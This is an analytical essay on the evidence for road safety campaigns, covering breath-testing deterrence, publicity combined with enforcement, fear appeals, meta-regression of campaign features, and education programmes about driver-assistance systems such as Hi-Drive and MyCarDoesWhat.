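Random breath testing lets police stop and test any driver, even one who shows no signs of drinking. Someone who feels able to drive normally after four beers, and may be right, can still fail the test. Global Road Safety Partnership's *Strategic principles of drink driving enforcement* concludes that the method works mainly by general deterrence. It catches few people per hour because few drivers are over the limit, but intensive testing can substantially reduce serious crashes at night, and the effect lasts at least two weeks after police leave.

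Australian police carried out more than 175 million breath tests between 2008 and 2019, and the share of tested drivers over the limit fell from 0.9% to 0.4%. In 2020 the pandemic cut testing by 52%, and according to a WHO manual the share rose back to 0.9% that year. The manual attributes the rise to the loss of general deterrence. If that were the whole explanation, the figures would be unusually clear evidence that the earlier progress depended on enforcement.

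Part of the rise probably has a more ordinary cause. The National Road Safety Data Hub's *Key insights*, the Australian government's own series, gives a lower figure for 2020 (0.7% in its table and 0.8% in its text). The number of drivers over the limit, calculated from the number of tests and the rounded percentages, did not clearly rise.

| Year | Breath tests | Share over the limit | Implied drivers over the limit | Fatal crashes involving drink-driving |
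|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15.2 million | 0.4% | 53,000–69,000 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 7.3 million | 0.7% | 47,000–55,000 | 15.3% |
| 2021 | 8.4 million | 0.6% | 46,000–54,000 | 15.2% |
| 2022 | 10.6 million | 0.6% | 59,000–69,000 | 14.2% |
| 2023 | 11.2 million | 0.5% | 50,000–62,000 | 12.0% |

Halving the number of truly random breath tests should halve the number of drivers who fail, unless more drivers are drinking, but tests were less random in 2020 than in 2019. The National Road Safety Data Hub's *Police enforcement data dictionary* (2025) records that Western Australia suspended random testing on 17 March 2020 and instead tested drivers based on their behaviour. Random testing resumed on 6 June at a reduced rate. Police in Canberra also suspended mass roadside tests. A spokesman told The Canberra Times, in *The 10 year drop in ACT roadside breath tests*, that positive samples had not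 noticeably decreased although officers tested fewer drivers. We would expect this if officers kept stopping drivers they suspected and dropped the mass checks, which catch very few drivers.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in 2019 police made 1 million tests of drivers they suspected, of which 3% were positive, and 14.25 million random tests, of which 0.2% were positive. That is 58,500 positives, or 0.4% of all tests. If police then cut the random tests to 6.3 million, while the number of targeted tests and the drivers' behavior did not change, the positive share would rise to 0.6%.

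Some of the change may be real. Drink-driving's share of fatal crashes, in the last column of the table, does not depend on whom the police chose to stop, and in 2020 it was the highest since 2014. But it rose by only two percentage points, and lockdowns changed who was on the road as well as how many police were checking. By 2023 the share had fallen to its lowest level since at least 2010, although police were still making 26% fewer tests than in 2019. The pandemic figures are consistent with a real but modest loss of deterrence, though they cannot show how large it was.

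The longer trend has a similar weakness. WHO credits intensive testing with cutting alcohol-related deaths by 62% among drivers and 72% among motorcyclists between 2008 and 2023, but police did fewer tests in 2023 than in 2008, and WHO's claim isn't based on a comparison with places that did not test. Roadside drug tests increased more than fivefold, yet over the same years the share of drivers killed who were found to have drugs in their system rose from 4% to 18%. Police still did about 20 breath tests for every drug test in 2024, so drug testing may have been too rare to deter drivers.

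Controlled studies give firmer support. Vaa and colleagues pooled nine results from Australian campaigns built around random breath testing and found 13.5% fewer crashes (CI 3.8 to 22.2). In Queensland, Tay found that serious crashes fell when police made more tests, and also when a higher proportion of tested drivers failed. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of the pandemic figures. Tay treats a high failure rate as a measure of how well police catch offenders, and therefore as deterrence, whereas the manual treats it as a sign that deterrence has broken down. The failure rate can mean either, which is another reason not to rely on it.

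### What publicity adds to policing

An evaluator who wants to separate publicity from enforcement can fit a model of the form

crashes = a + bE + cP + dEP,

where E is the amount of enforcement and P the amount of publicity. The terms b and c capture what each does without the other. The interaction term d captures what the combination does beyond the sum of the two.

Hoekstra and Wegman report a 2005 study by the road safety researcher Richard Tay of serious crashes involving young men, which tested the separate and combined effects of enforcement and publicity. Against drink-driving, enforcement and publicity each worked separately and combining them added nothing further, so in the formula b and c are negative and d is about zero. Against speeding, only the combination had a significant effect, so b and c are about zero and d is negative. Tay's explanation is that many drivers regard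 speeding fines as a way for governments to raise money. The advertisements showed the severe consequences of crashes, which may have given drivers a reason for the fines and made the enforcement look less cynical.

The speeding result needs replication. *The Relationship Between Public Education And Law Enforcement Campaigns*, another analysis of serious speed-related crashes, found that publicity and enforcement each had an effect, but that their combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two. That is the opposite pattern, with b and c negative and d positive. The effects may differ between places and groups of drivers, or the models may not reliably separate two measures that authorities tend to increase at the same time. The drink-driving result has somewhat better support. *Drink Driving Enforcement and Publicity Campaigns* (2005) reanalysed disputed data from the state of Victoria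 and found that the campaigns there were effective under a range of model assumptions.

Click It or Ticket, an American seat-belt programme, gives more direct evidence. Each campaign begins with news coverage announcing that police will ticket people without belts. Paid advertisements then repeat the warning, and about a week later police begin two weeks of intensive ticketing. *Evaluation of Click It or Ticket Model Programs* (Solomon, Ulmer and Preusser, 2002) compared 18 states around Memorial Day in May 2002. All 18 increased enforcement. Ten ran the whole programme, four bought less advertising or departed from the programme in other ways, and four, including western Massachusetts, bought no advertising. Roadside observers counted how many people wore belts.

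| | Full programme (10 states) | Some paid advertising (4) | No paid advertising (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising per resident | 6–33 cents | 2–6 cents | 0 |
| Belt tickets per 10,000 residents | 22.5 | 10.8 | 21.8 |
| Had heard of the police effort, before → after | 16% → 59% | 10% → 34% | 13% → 25% |
| Belt use before | 68.5% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Belt use after | 77.1% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| Change (percentage points) | +8.6 | +2.7 | +0.5 |

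On a simple average of the state figures, police in the groups in the first and last columns wrote about the same number of tickets per resident, yet belt use rose by 8.6 points where the ticketing was publicised and hardly at all where it wasn't. Without publicity, only the people who get tickets, and perhaps their friends, learn about the enforcement. In the ten full-programme states, observers also measured belt use at each stage. It rose only modestly during the publicity before ticketing began, and in every state the large increase came after the police started. One week is a short trial for advertising, and advertisements that announce future tickets give people a reason to wait. Still, the two comparisons suggest that neither publicity nor ticketing would have achieved much alone.

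The states were not a random sample, and each chose how much to advertise. Those without paid advertising started with higher belt use and had less room to improve, though Washington and Texas, which ran the full programme, gained 8.7 and 5.9 points from starting levels above 80%. Vermont and West Virginia started low and gained far more than the rest, and without them the average gain for the full programme is 6.5 points. Three of the four states without paid advertising measured the change with only small surveys. The number of tickets per resident did not predict the gain. Indiana wrote 40 per 10,000 residents and gained 3 points, while Washington wrote 9 and gained almost three times as much.

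Solomon and colleagues did their final counts within a week or two of the campaign and note that such gains usually start to shrink soon afterwards. This is presumably one reason the programme, which went nationwide in May 2003, was repeated each May. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, states' annual spending on advertising fell from $23 million in 2005 to $17 million in 2007, and they also wrote fewer tickets.

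### Campaigns that offered a way out, or announced a rule

The American drink-driving campaigns that ran without added enforcement suggest that some campaigns can work without it. One practical difference between drink-driving and speeding is that a driver who has been drinking can get home another way. In the studies that Hoekstra and Wegman cite, the success of advertisements about drink-driving and fatigue depended most on whether they offered a suitable alternative, such as a designated driver or another form of transport. Speeding has no such alternative, so a campaign can only advise drivers to slow down, which they do not want to do.

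WHO is less favourable to this approach, and counts designated-driver programmes among the ineffective measures that the alcohol industry promotes in preference to lower alcohol limits and intensive testing. Both positions can be right if advertisements that suggest a taxi work better than ones that only frighten people, but neither kind works as well as breath testing. Hoekstra and Wegman are also comparing advertisements with each other, while the WHO manual compares policies.

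New rules are another exception, because nobody can follow a rule they have not heard of. When Sweden moved the duty to yield at pedestrian crossings from pedestrians to drivers, the national road administration ran a campaign to announce it. Vaa and colleagues report that 97% of people became aware of the change and that pedestrians' waiting times at crossings fell considerably. The campaign's task was unusually simple, because the information was new, short and true of every crossing, and drivers could act on it at once. Vaa and colleagues also stress that none of the six Swedish campaigns they examined consisted of information alone. This one accompanied a change in the law, so the shorter waits are not the effect of the announcement by itself.

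The threat of a rule may change behaviour before the rule is in force. New Zealand amended its transport law in December 1992, then introduced compulsory breath testing in April 1993, speed cameras in October 1993 and hard-hitting television advertisements in October 1995. Earlier research had found no significant effect of the testing, cameras or advertisements on young men. *Fatal Crashes Involving Young Male Drivers* (Tay, 2001) estimated the date of any change from monthly crash counts, rather than testing chosen dates. The method assumes that the counts vary by chance around one average before some date and another after it, and finds the date that makes the observed counts most probable. That date was December 1992, when parliament was dealing with the amendment. Fatal crashes involving a man under 25 fell from an average of 19.5 a month before then to 13.8 afterwards, a drop of 29%.

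Tay concludes that the public debate and the government's signal were enough to change young men's driving, and that later enforcement was needed to sustain the change. The timing gives this some support, but the method locates only one change and always finds a best date for it, and the study gives no margin of error for that date. The analysis also had no comparison group, such as older drivers, so anything else that made New Zealand's roads safer from late 1992 would produce the same result.

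The effect of an announcement can fade quickly, as it did in Britain after the Road Safety Act of 1967 introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers. According to UK government figures (2012), alcohol's share of crashes fell from 25% in 1967 to 15% a year later, then rose steadily to more than 35% by 1975. One explanation, from deterrence theory, is that drivers at first overestimated their chance of being breath-tested, then learned from experience how small it was. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because alcohol's share would also rise if other kinds of crash became rarer.

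### When training makes drivers overconfident

If ignorance is seldom the obstacle, teaching people more about driving should do little for safety, and trials of driver education have mostly supported this. Fisa and colleagues add that a review by Elder and colleagues found insufficient evidence that school programmes against drink-driving work. According to WHO, school driver education and courses for people who already have a licence may increase risk-taking, and training in advanced skills can lead to more crashes among car drivers and motorcyclists.

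The manual's explanation is that such courses raise confidence, and confident drivers take more risks. Suppose a skid course raises the speed at which a driver can safely take an icy bend from 50 to 55 km/h, but the driver comes away believing that 65 is safe. The driver is now more skilled but also in more danger. In the terms used for automation, the course has damaged calibration, though the driver places too much trust in their own ability rather than in a machine.

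WHO reports that supervised practice on the road does make novice drivers safer, as does graduated licensing, which gives them full driving rights in stages. Novices lack skill and experience, which practice can provide, and a staged licence limits the risks they can take while they learn. A skid course for experienced drivers neither fills such a gap nor limits the risks they can take.

### Ignorance, motive or opportunity

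WHO sorts the causes of behaviour into capability, opportunity and motivation. Capability includes knowing what to do and being able to do it. Opportunity covers physical and social surroundings, such as whether there is a bus home. This makes the cases look less contradictory. Swedish drivers needed to learn a new rule, and a campaign could tell them. People who had driven to a bar needed another way home, and an advertisement could at least point to one. Speeding drivers and people who didn't wear seat belts had the knowledge and the means but saw no reason to change, and their behaviour improved when someone gave them a reason.

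Click It or Ticket shows that lack of knowledge and lack of motive are not always separate problems. Before it began, 72% of people in the full-programme states had already seen or heard a message encouraging belt use within the past month, but most of them did not know that the police were about to hand out tickets. Telling them mattered because it gave them a new reason to wear a belt.

Sorting cases after the event risks circularity if the only evidence that motive was the obstacle is that enforcement worked. The test is more useful if a campaigner applies it in advance. One way is to watch how drivers react to a patrol car, since those who brake show that they know the limit. Another is to ask people, as ESRA did, what they approve of and what they did last month. If the answers differ widely, more persuasion would achieve little.

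Whether a campaign about driver assistance works without enforcement may depend on why a driver makes a mistake, even when the mistake looks the same. For example, three drivers might let lane-keeping steer them along a road with worn markings. The first has never heard that worn markings can cause the system to fail. The second knows this but is reading a message on the phone. The third also knows and is watching the road, but cannot tell whether the system has stopped detecting the lines. A leaflet about worn markings would help only the first.

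## Which features of road safety campaigns go with larger effects

Campaigners without police support can still choose who delivers the message, where, for how long and in what tone. Vaa and colleagues looked for the choices that go with larger falls in crashes, and the CAST researchers, including Vaa, later did the same with a larger set of results. Both teams compared campaigns that others had already run, so their findings suggest what to try but do not prove what works.

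### How meta-regression works

The simplest way to study a feature is to compare the average result of campaigns that had it with the average of those that did not. This can mislead if the two groups also differ in other ways. Suppose that every drink-driving campaign cuts crashes by 20% and every speeding campaign by 5%, whether or not anyone talks to drivers in person. If 8 of 10 campaigns with personal contact are about drink-driving, and only 2 of 10 campaigns without it are, the average reductions are 17% and 8%. Personal contact then seems to add nine percentage points, although it has no effect.

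Meta-regression reduces this problem by estimating the contribution of several features at once. In simplified form, the researchers fit an equation such as

ln(odds ratio) = b₀ + b₁ × personal contact + b₂ × roadside delivery + b₃ × drink-driving theme,

where each feature is 1 if the campaign had it and 0 if it did not, and results with more data count for more. If b₁ came out at −0.15, campaigns with personal contact would have about 14% fewer crashes than campaigns with the same values on the other features. In the invented example, b₁ would be zero.

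The method can adjust only for features that someone recorded. If campaigns with personal contact also had keener organisers, b₁ would include the effect of that keenness. The method also can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. The Dutch campaigns in Vaa and colleagues' data were all about speeding, and all used police enforcement and roadside signs telling drivers they were speeding. The effect for the Netherlands was significant (p = 0.0105), but the regression can't show which of these features was responsible.

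The CAST researchers also revised their equations after looking at the data, which tends to make p-values misleadingly low. *Manual for Designing, Implementing, and Evaluating Road Safety Communication Campaigns* (Delhomme, De Dobbeleer and colleagues, 2009) gives an early version of the results. Seven features together accounted for only 30% of the variation in crash results. The manual strongly advises against using the results without considering how the researchers produced them.

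### Personal contact and roadside delivery

| Feature | Crashes, Vaa and colleagues | Crashes, early CAST model | Seat-belt use, early CAST model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | larger effect (p = 0.0032) | larger, not significant (p = 0.12) | larger, not significant |
| Roadside delivery | not significant | larger effect (p < 0.01) | larger effect (p < 0.05) |
| Short duration | larger effect (p = 0.0002) | larger effect | no clear link |
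| Enforcement | no clear difference | nearly significant (p = 0.06) | not significant |
| TV, radio and newspapers together | not significant | smaller effect (p < 0.01) | no clear link |

Personal contact here covers talks, group discussions, conversations and personal letters. If such contact made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about three times in a thousand (p = 0.0032). In their final analysis, Phillips and colleagues also linked personal communication to fewer crashes.

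The way Vaa and colleagues classified campaigns weakens this result. They coded a campaign as using personal influence when they had good reason to believe it had made its audience think consciously about the message. That is partly a judgment about whether the campaign affected its audience, so a coder who knew that crashes had fallen might have been more likely to make it. Letters and conversations are easier to classify objectively, but the published summary does not report them separately.

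Phillips and colleagues suggest that a message works better when it is personal and reaches people close in time and place to the behavior it targets. A driver may read a letter addressed to them by name more carefully than an advertisement, and a driver who sees a sign about speed can slow down at once. Vaa and colleagues link personal contact to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory in which careful thinking about an argument is the "central route" to persuasion. Attitudes changed this way tend to last longer than those changed by a catchy slogan.

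A small Belgian experiment supports the point about attention. Adamos and colleagues describe how researchers put seat-belt billboards on college campuses for one group, projected the same material on a lecture-room screen for another, and showed a control group nothing. The campus billboards made no difference. The lecture-room group became more confident and more motivated to wear a belt, and more of them intended to. But they probably guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, and nobody checked whether they wore seat belts afterward.

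Personal campaigns may instead do better because they tend to be small local projects, which are easier to run well and whose organisers are more likely to publish a success than a failure. That could help explain the 39% average for local campaigns, which comes from few results. In the seat-belt model, campaigns confined to a limited area, such as one organisation or car park, did better (p < 0.001), which fits either explanation. In Vaa and colleagues' separate analysis of 99 studies of health campaigns, on subjects such as diet, exercise and HIV, large campaigns did better than small ones. Personal influence still went with larger effects, and adding it to mass communication worked better than mass communication alone. Small scale is therefore less likely to explain the whole advantage of personal campaigns, though health campaigns may differ from road safety campaigns.

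Roadside delivery has the more consistent support in the CAST data, but what a sign displays matters. One American state showed the year's road deaths on electronic highway signs for one week each month. *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022) reports that crashes over the 10 km after a sign rose by 1.35% in those weeks. Some signs did not show a death count throughout those weeks, so the paper used the campaign schedule to estimate the effect of the display itself, a 4.5% rise. It compares this to raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. Madsen and Hall (2022), in *The Dark Side of Nudges*, argue that the statistics distract drivers when they should be watching the road.

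This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the meta-regressions, because the same roads displayed the message in some weeks and not in others. It does not show that roadside messages are harmful in general. A sign that displays a driver's own speed makes it obvious what to do, while a death count is upsetting to think about and doesn't suggest any particular action. CAST recommends reaching people both on and off the road, especially when the behaviour is a habit, but adds that this needs further testing.

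### Short campaigns with a single theme

Campaigns that lasted less than 200 days did better than longer ones in Vaa and colleagues' analysis. Phillips and colleagues found a benefit for campaigns shorter than a month, but only in some of their analyses. Vaa and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how long a campaign can usefully focus on one theme. Averaging may also explain part of the pattern. If a campaign cuts crashes by 12% for three months and then has no further effect, its measured effect is 12% over those three months but about 3% over the whole year, even though the number of crashes prevented is the same.

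The evidence that single-theme campaigns work better comes from subgroup averages, not from meta-regression. Campaigns that covered several themes had no detectable effect on crashes (+1.0%, CI −6.7 to +9.3). Drink-driving campaigns did clearly better, but speeding campaigns, which also have a single theme, had an uncertain effect of −8.5% (CI −19.9 to +3.4). The remaining single-theme campaigns reduced crashes by 10.4%, but judging by the published intervals, their advantage over multi-theme campaigns just misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The advantage of a single theme may therefore be largely an advantage of drink-driving as a subject, though police can also enforce one rule more easily than several.

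Enforcement appears to have a weaker effect in these regressions than in the direct comparisons of campaigns with and without it. Vaa and colleagues were surprised to find no substantial difference between campaigns with different accompanying measures. They suggest that the Australian and Dutch campaigns relied heavily on the police, so the regression terms for those countries already included the effect of enforcement. In the CAST analysis of crashes, enforcement came close to statistical significance under a random-effects model.

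### Fear and self-efficacy

Many campaigns try to frighten people, often with graphic crash scenes. Hoekstra and Wegman describe campaigners who take children crying after a lesson as proof that the method works. Crying shows that the lesson upset the children, but the campaign is meant to change how people drive.

*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments, with 3,044 participants, that compared people who saw a threatening message with a control group. The messages greatly increased fear in the four experiments that measured it (a correlation of r = 0.64, or roughly 1.7 standard deviations), but had almost no effect on driving outcomes (r = 0.03, CI −0.01 to 0.07, or roughly 0.06 standard deviations). Most of the driving outcomes were people's stated intentions, and the rest came from simulators or video tests,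 so the experiments provide little evidence about behaviour on real roads. However, the messages had little effect even on intentions, which are usually easier to change than behaviour.

One explanation comes from the extended parallel process model, a widely used theory of fear messages. People first judge whether a danger is serious and could affect them, and they ignore the message if the danger seems trivial or remote. Otherwise, they ask whether the recommended action would help and whether they could carry it out. People with self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to act, try to control the danger, for example by slowing down. People who feel helpless try to control their fear by telling themselves that it will never happen to them or by avoiding the message.

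Fear can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In five of the experiments that Carey and colleagues reviewed, people who drew self-esteem from their driving reported stronger intentions to take risks after a message about death. Young men are the usual target of such messages and among the least responsive to them. Hoekstra and Wegman cite a frightening drink-driving campaign after which fatal crashes fell among women of all ages and men aged 35 to 54, but not among the men aged 18 to 24 it targeted.

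Carey and Sarma (2016), in *Threat appeals in health communication*, tested the role of self-efficacy, here the belief that one can drive safely, with 62 Irish men aged 18 to 24. The study's advertisement showed a young driver accelerating while ropes tightened around his arms and legs and cut into him. Combining it with material meant to strengthen the men's self-efficacy led them to choose lower speeds in a video task. In a further experiment with 81 participants, anger seemed to cancel the benefit. Both experiments measured only short-term effects. The researchers had planned to recruit 112 men for the speed experiment but reported the result of a preliminary analysis at 62. Analysing data early makes a chance finding more likely, so the result needs repeating.

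Researchers still disagree about how often fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents think they are effective only in very rare cases, while supporters think they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Much of the newer evidence doesn't measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024, and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured what people did, and it found that adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

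### Testing the message, and having a theory

Few campaign designers find out beforehand how their audience will respond. Adamos and colleagues report that of CAST's 437 results, only 60 came from campaigns whose designers had consulted a sample of the target group, and 81 from campaigns with an explicit psychological theory. Designers most often based a campaign's content on an earlier campaign, so ineffective ideas can be passed on as easily as good ones.

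Delhomme and colleagues cite a 1999 analysis in which theory-based campaigns reduced crashes by 20.1% and others by 3.5%. The analysis compared one feature at a time and did not correct for publication bias. Theory-based campaigns may also have had researchers on the team and larger budgets, so the gap probably overstates the effect of using a theory. The CAST regression models do not include theory or audience consultation as features.

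The case for testing messages therefore rests more on preventing errors than on measured gains. Hoekstra and Wegman cite campaigns against tired driving that show people asleep at the wheel, or a pillow in place of the steering wheel. Such pictures might make viewers sleepier, but the evaluations did not measure this. The European Commission's current advice, summarised in the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *European Road Safety Charter publishes guide on effective road safety awareness campaigns* (2025), is to test whether messages "resonate with the target audience". Hoekstra and Wegman want designers to go further by showing the campaign to some people and not to others, then comparing the two groups' behaviour, or at least their intentions.

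People's opinions of a message can be a poor guide even to the feelings it arouses. Before their main experiments, Carey and Sarma showed 61 young men one of three frightening advertisements or a neutral one. The advertisement that viewers rated most frightening did not significantly raise their heart rate, but the one with the ropes raised it by about 14 beats a minute. A useful way to test a campaign about an automated system would be to show people correct and incorrect outputs and record which they accept. In the worked example of the general warning, such a test would have shown before the launch that people became warier but no better at spotting errors.

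| Feature | Evidence | Strength | For a campaign about an automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | Larger falls in crashes in two analyses | Moderate; coding and small projects may inflate it | Explain the limits in person, for instance when a buyer collects the car |
| Delivery close to the act | Larger effects on crashes and belt use, but death counts on signs raised crashes | Moderate; depends on the content | Give a brief instruction where the system tends to fail, and check that it does not distract |
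| Short duration | Larger effects under 200 days | Weak to moderate | Run short bursts, for instance after an update changes what the system can do |
| Single theme | No detectable effect from multi-theme campaigns | Weak; may reflect drink-driving | Teach one kind of failure at a time |
| Enforcement | Close to significant in the CAST regression; stronger in direct comparisons | Moderate | Hard to copy where nobody can see how people use the system |
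| Fear | Large effect on fear, almost none on driving outcomes | Fairly strong evidence against fear alone | After showing a crash, show what the driver could have done to prevent it |
| Explicit theory | 20.1% against 3.5% fewer crashes in an early analysis | Weak | Find out why people misjudge the system before writing the message |
| Testing on the audience | Few campaigns did it, and no regression isolates its effect | Sound reasoning, little data | Measure whether people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones |

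## Public campaigns about driver assistance and AI, and what they measured

Hi-Drive, a European research project on automated driving, ran a campaign that combined mass publicity with in-person teaching. Volkswagen coordinates the project, the European Union helps to fund it, and its partners include 11 motoring clubs. According to *Outcomes of the educational campaign and driver training* (Beckmann, Fesalbon and colleagues, 2025), the campaign aimed to correct misconceptions about automated driving, encourage safe driving and "promote the potential benefits of automated vehicles".

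### Hi-Drive's social media campaign

From 6 November 2023 to the end of October 2024, motoring clubs posted messages on social media in 11 countries, from Finland to Spain. The messages covered 14 functions, including blind-spot warnings and a system that takes over the driving in traffic jams. The clubs' federation, FIA Region I, wrote the posts and supplied 15 pictures and a three-minute video about the levels of automation. It advised each club to post at least three times a month. The Croatian club also showed campaign videos in its programme on public television, and the Hungarian club described the systems in a newsletter with more than 30,000 readers.

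The organisers reported results in impressions. An impression is one appearance of a post in someone's feed, whether or not that person reads it, and one person can account for many.

| Channel | Impressions, November 2023 to December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,045,921 |
| Instagram | 551,016 |
| X | 360,650 |
| LinkedIn | 108,721 |
| Clubs' websites | 7,823 |
| Total | 2,074,131 |

The 11 countries have about 375 million inhabitants, so this is roughly one impression for every 180 people over 14 months. Most of the audience already followed a motoring club and probably knew more about cars than the average driver. The campaign measured only exposure, the first in the chain of outcomes leading to harm, and impressions overstate exposure.

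The posts also gave little of the detail that drivers need to tell when a system will fail. Most reminded drivers to stay alert, but the lane-keeping message that Beckmann and colleagues quote as an example explains only that the system detects the lane with sensors, can give a warning and gently steers the car back to the centre. Instructors in Hi-Drive's own courses did teach the system's limits, explaining that its cameras depend on lane markings, so it may be unreliable on many secondary roads, and on main roads in fog, heavy rain or snow. The posts had two million impressions, while 172 people took the courses.

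### Hi-Drive's courses

Four clubs (in Germany, Spain, Slovenia and Belgium) and a German research institute ran the courses between September 2024 and March 2025. The clubs' courses lasted about half a day. They began in a classroom, moved to a closed track and finished on public roads, usually with two or three learners and an instructor in each car. The institute taught seven drivers in a simulator instead.

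The simulator course came closest to teaching people when they could rely on the system. Its last drive showed them situations in which adaptive cruise control did not react to stationary vehicles, lost track of the car ahead or accelerated into a curve. Hi-Drive's curriculum had left automatic emergency braking out of the practical sessions, because the driver does not have to operate it, and covered it in the classroom with the stated aim of avoiding overconfidence. The Slovenian course nevertheless had learners drive at an inflatable target and let the car brake for itself, and each experienced this four times. This exercise is more doubtful, because people who repeatedly feel a system work may come to trust it more than a classroom warning can correct, though the published results do not distinguish between the sites on this point.

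Participants filled in a questionnaire before and after the course. In one part, they marked statements about four systems as true or false, and their scores rose for all four (p < 0.001). Based on the test statistics, the improvement was about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest for half a day of close instruction. In the other part, they rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

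| | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the systems | 3.63 | 3.60 | 0.70 |
| Perceived safety | 4.13 | 4.12 | 0.79 |
| Ease of use | 3.65 | 4.03 | < 0.001 |
| Usefulness | 3.82 | 3.98 | 0.005 |
| Willingness to use, all systems | 4.13 | 4.26 | 0.012 |
| Willingness to use lane-keeping | 3.74 | 4.03 | < 0.001 |
| Willingness to use adaptive cruise control | 3.96 | 4.13 | 0.004 |
| Willingness to use emergency braking | 4.16 | 4.25 | 0.067 |
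| Willingness to use blind-spot monitoring | 4.34 | 4.39 | 0.34 |

Average trust did not change, and a shift of more than about 0.2 points in either direction is very unlikely. The course could still have improved calibration without changing the average, by lowering trust among people who trusted the systems too much and raising it among those who trusted them too little. In that case the answers should have moved closer together, but their standard deviation only fell from 0.74 to 0.71, so there is little sign that this happened. The question was also about the systems in general, so it could not show whether people now trusted lane-keeping more on a motorway and less on a country road.

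The same problem affects the largest rise in willingness after the course, which was for lane-keeping, a system the instructors had described as unreliable on many secondary roads. People may have meant they were more willing to use it on motorways, which would be good calibration, or everywhere.

Beckmann and colleagues describe no control group. People may do better the second time they answer the same questions because they have thought about them in between, and learners who enjoyed a free day on a test track may rate the systems generously. The participants were also unusual. In Slovenia, about 400 people applied for 54 places. Across all sites, 135 of the 172 participants were men, the average participant had held a licence for 27 years, and 57% already used driver assistance every day.

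All fourteen instructors interviewed thought the training had improved drivers' understanding and confidence. They also reported that hands-on experience had improved trust, but the questionnaires do not show this. They said many learners had not known that their cars had these functions. Older drivers often switched off functions they did not understand, and found it hard to apply what they had learned in a different car. Designs and names vary so much between brands that the instructors themselves had to study each model.

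Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the programme helped people to calibrate their expectations and use the technology responsibly, but they measured knowledge, attitudes and intentions, and their measurements ended on the day of the course. They did not check how participants drove a month later, or whether participants took over sooner when a system failed. They ask for further research on how drivers behave in critical situations and on the long-term effect on safety.

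Cost limits the scale of such teaching. The Slovenian club needed eight instructors and seven cars to teach 54 people in a day. The instructors considered individual sessions expensive and suggested that car dealers or companies with vehicle fleets could provide the training.

### MyCarDoesWhat and other American campaigns

The best-known American campaign is MyCarDoesWhat, built by the University of Iowa and the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation. The money came from the settlement of a lawsuit over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars (MyCarDoesWhat, 2017). Before the launch, the university surveyed 2,015 drivers about nine safety features to find out what people needed to learn. The campaign went online in April 2015, and in October the National Safety Council (2015) presented it in Washington with the US transportation secretary. It used videos, quizzes, games, social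 media and a website, and ultimately aimed to reduce crashes, injuries and deaths.

The organisers measured awareness and attitudes and did not try to measure crashes. MyCarDoesWhat's *ADAS Sentiment Analysis* (2016) describes greater awareness and changed attitudes as indicators of potential behaviour change, and treats social media as a source of data on both. The analysts examined 50,000 posts on Facebook, Twitter and Google+ from January 2014 to August 2016. According to Safety+Health's *Public has positive perception of vehicle safety features, NSC analysis shows*, posts about driver assistance rose by 21% after the campaign launched, and positive conversations about it rose by 27%.

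If both figures count posts, most of the increase in positive conversations came from people talking more about the subject. The positive share would have grown by about 5% (1.27 / 1.21), for example from 40% to 42%. The comparison also has no control group. Tesla released its Autopilot software in October 2015, in the middle of the period, and that alone would have given people a lot to post about.

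A more basic problem is that this analysis measures attitude rather than understanding. It would count a post calling lane-keeping useless on the road to work as negative, even if the driver who wrote it understood the system perfectly. A campaign that taught people about limitations well might produce more such posts.

Bukowski (2016) reports that, in an evaluation of the campaign's website, a large majority of searches were for specific car models, which the site did not cover. Visitors wanted to know about their own cars. General material can explain what adaptive cruise control is, but whether a particular car will brake for a stationary lorry depends on the model. The Hi-Drive instructors had the same difficulty with their mix of brands. MyCarDoesWhat planned new material on upcoming technologies and wanted partners to distribute it at dealerships, where people could at least relate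 a general explanation to a particular car.

Other American efforts have been less concerned with supervision. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, non-profit organisations and academics, runs a library of resources and wants to bring the conversation about automated vehicles to the public "so everyone can play a role in shaping our transportation future". In October 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, began a public campaign called Let's Talk Self-Driving, with the National Safety Council among its partners. Waymo's passengers do not have to supervise the car or take over from it, so they decide only whether to ride. People who learn from such a campaign to trust a driverless taxi could mistakenly trust their own car in the same way.

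The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emphasize ADAS's Positive Impact on Enhancing Driver Control* (2024) draws lessons from the first phase of Tech-Celerate Now, a federal programme to speed up the adoption of driver assistance in trucks. The evaluators surveyed truck drivers and haulage companies before and after the outreach. One lesson was that campaigners should stress how the technology enhances drivers' control, to counter the belief that it reduces their role. This advice is meant to persuade drivers, some of whom will be wrong to fear for their role, but others may have noticed that a system that steers and brakes leaves them less to do, which is one reason attention lapses. According to Transport Topics' *Industry Groups Updating ADAS Adoption Information*, the second phase is meant to spur further adoption.

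### How little the states have done

In 2024 the Minnesota Department of Transportation was considering a campaign of its own. Its report, *Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), describes a survey that asked state transport and public safety agencies across the country what they had done. Of the eleven that replied, only Pennsylvania had produced any educational material, which consisted of conference presentations, a brochure and social media posts. Its respondent could not supply links to the materials, and the researchers could not find them on the agency's website.

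Four of the other agencies were considering materials, but only the District of Columbia thought it could start within six months. The remaining six had no such plans. North Dakota's respondent thought interest might grow once most vehicles had these functions, which is late for a campaign meant to prepare people. Too few agencies replied to establish how many states are inactive. But an agency with a campaign would have had good reason to reply, so the true proportion with one is unlikely to be much higher than one in 11.

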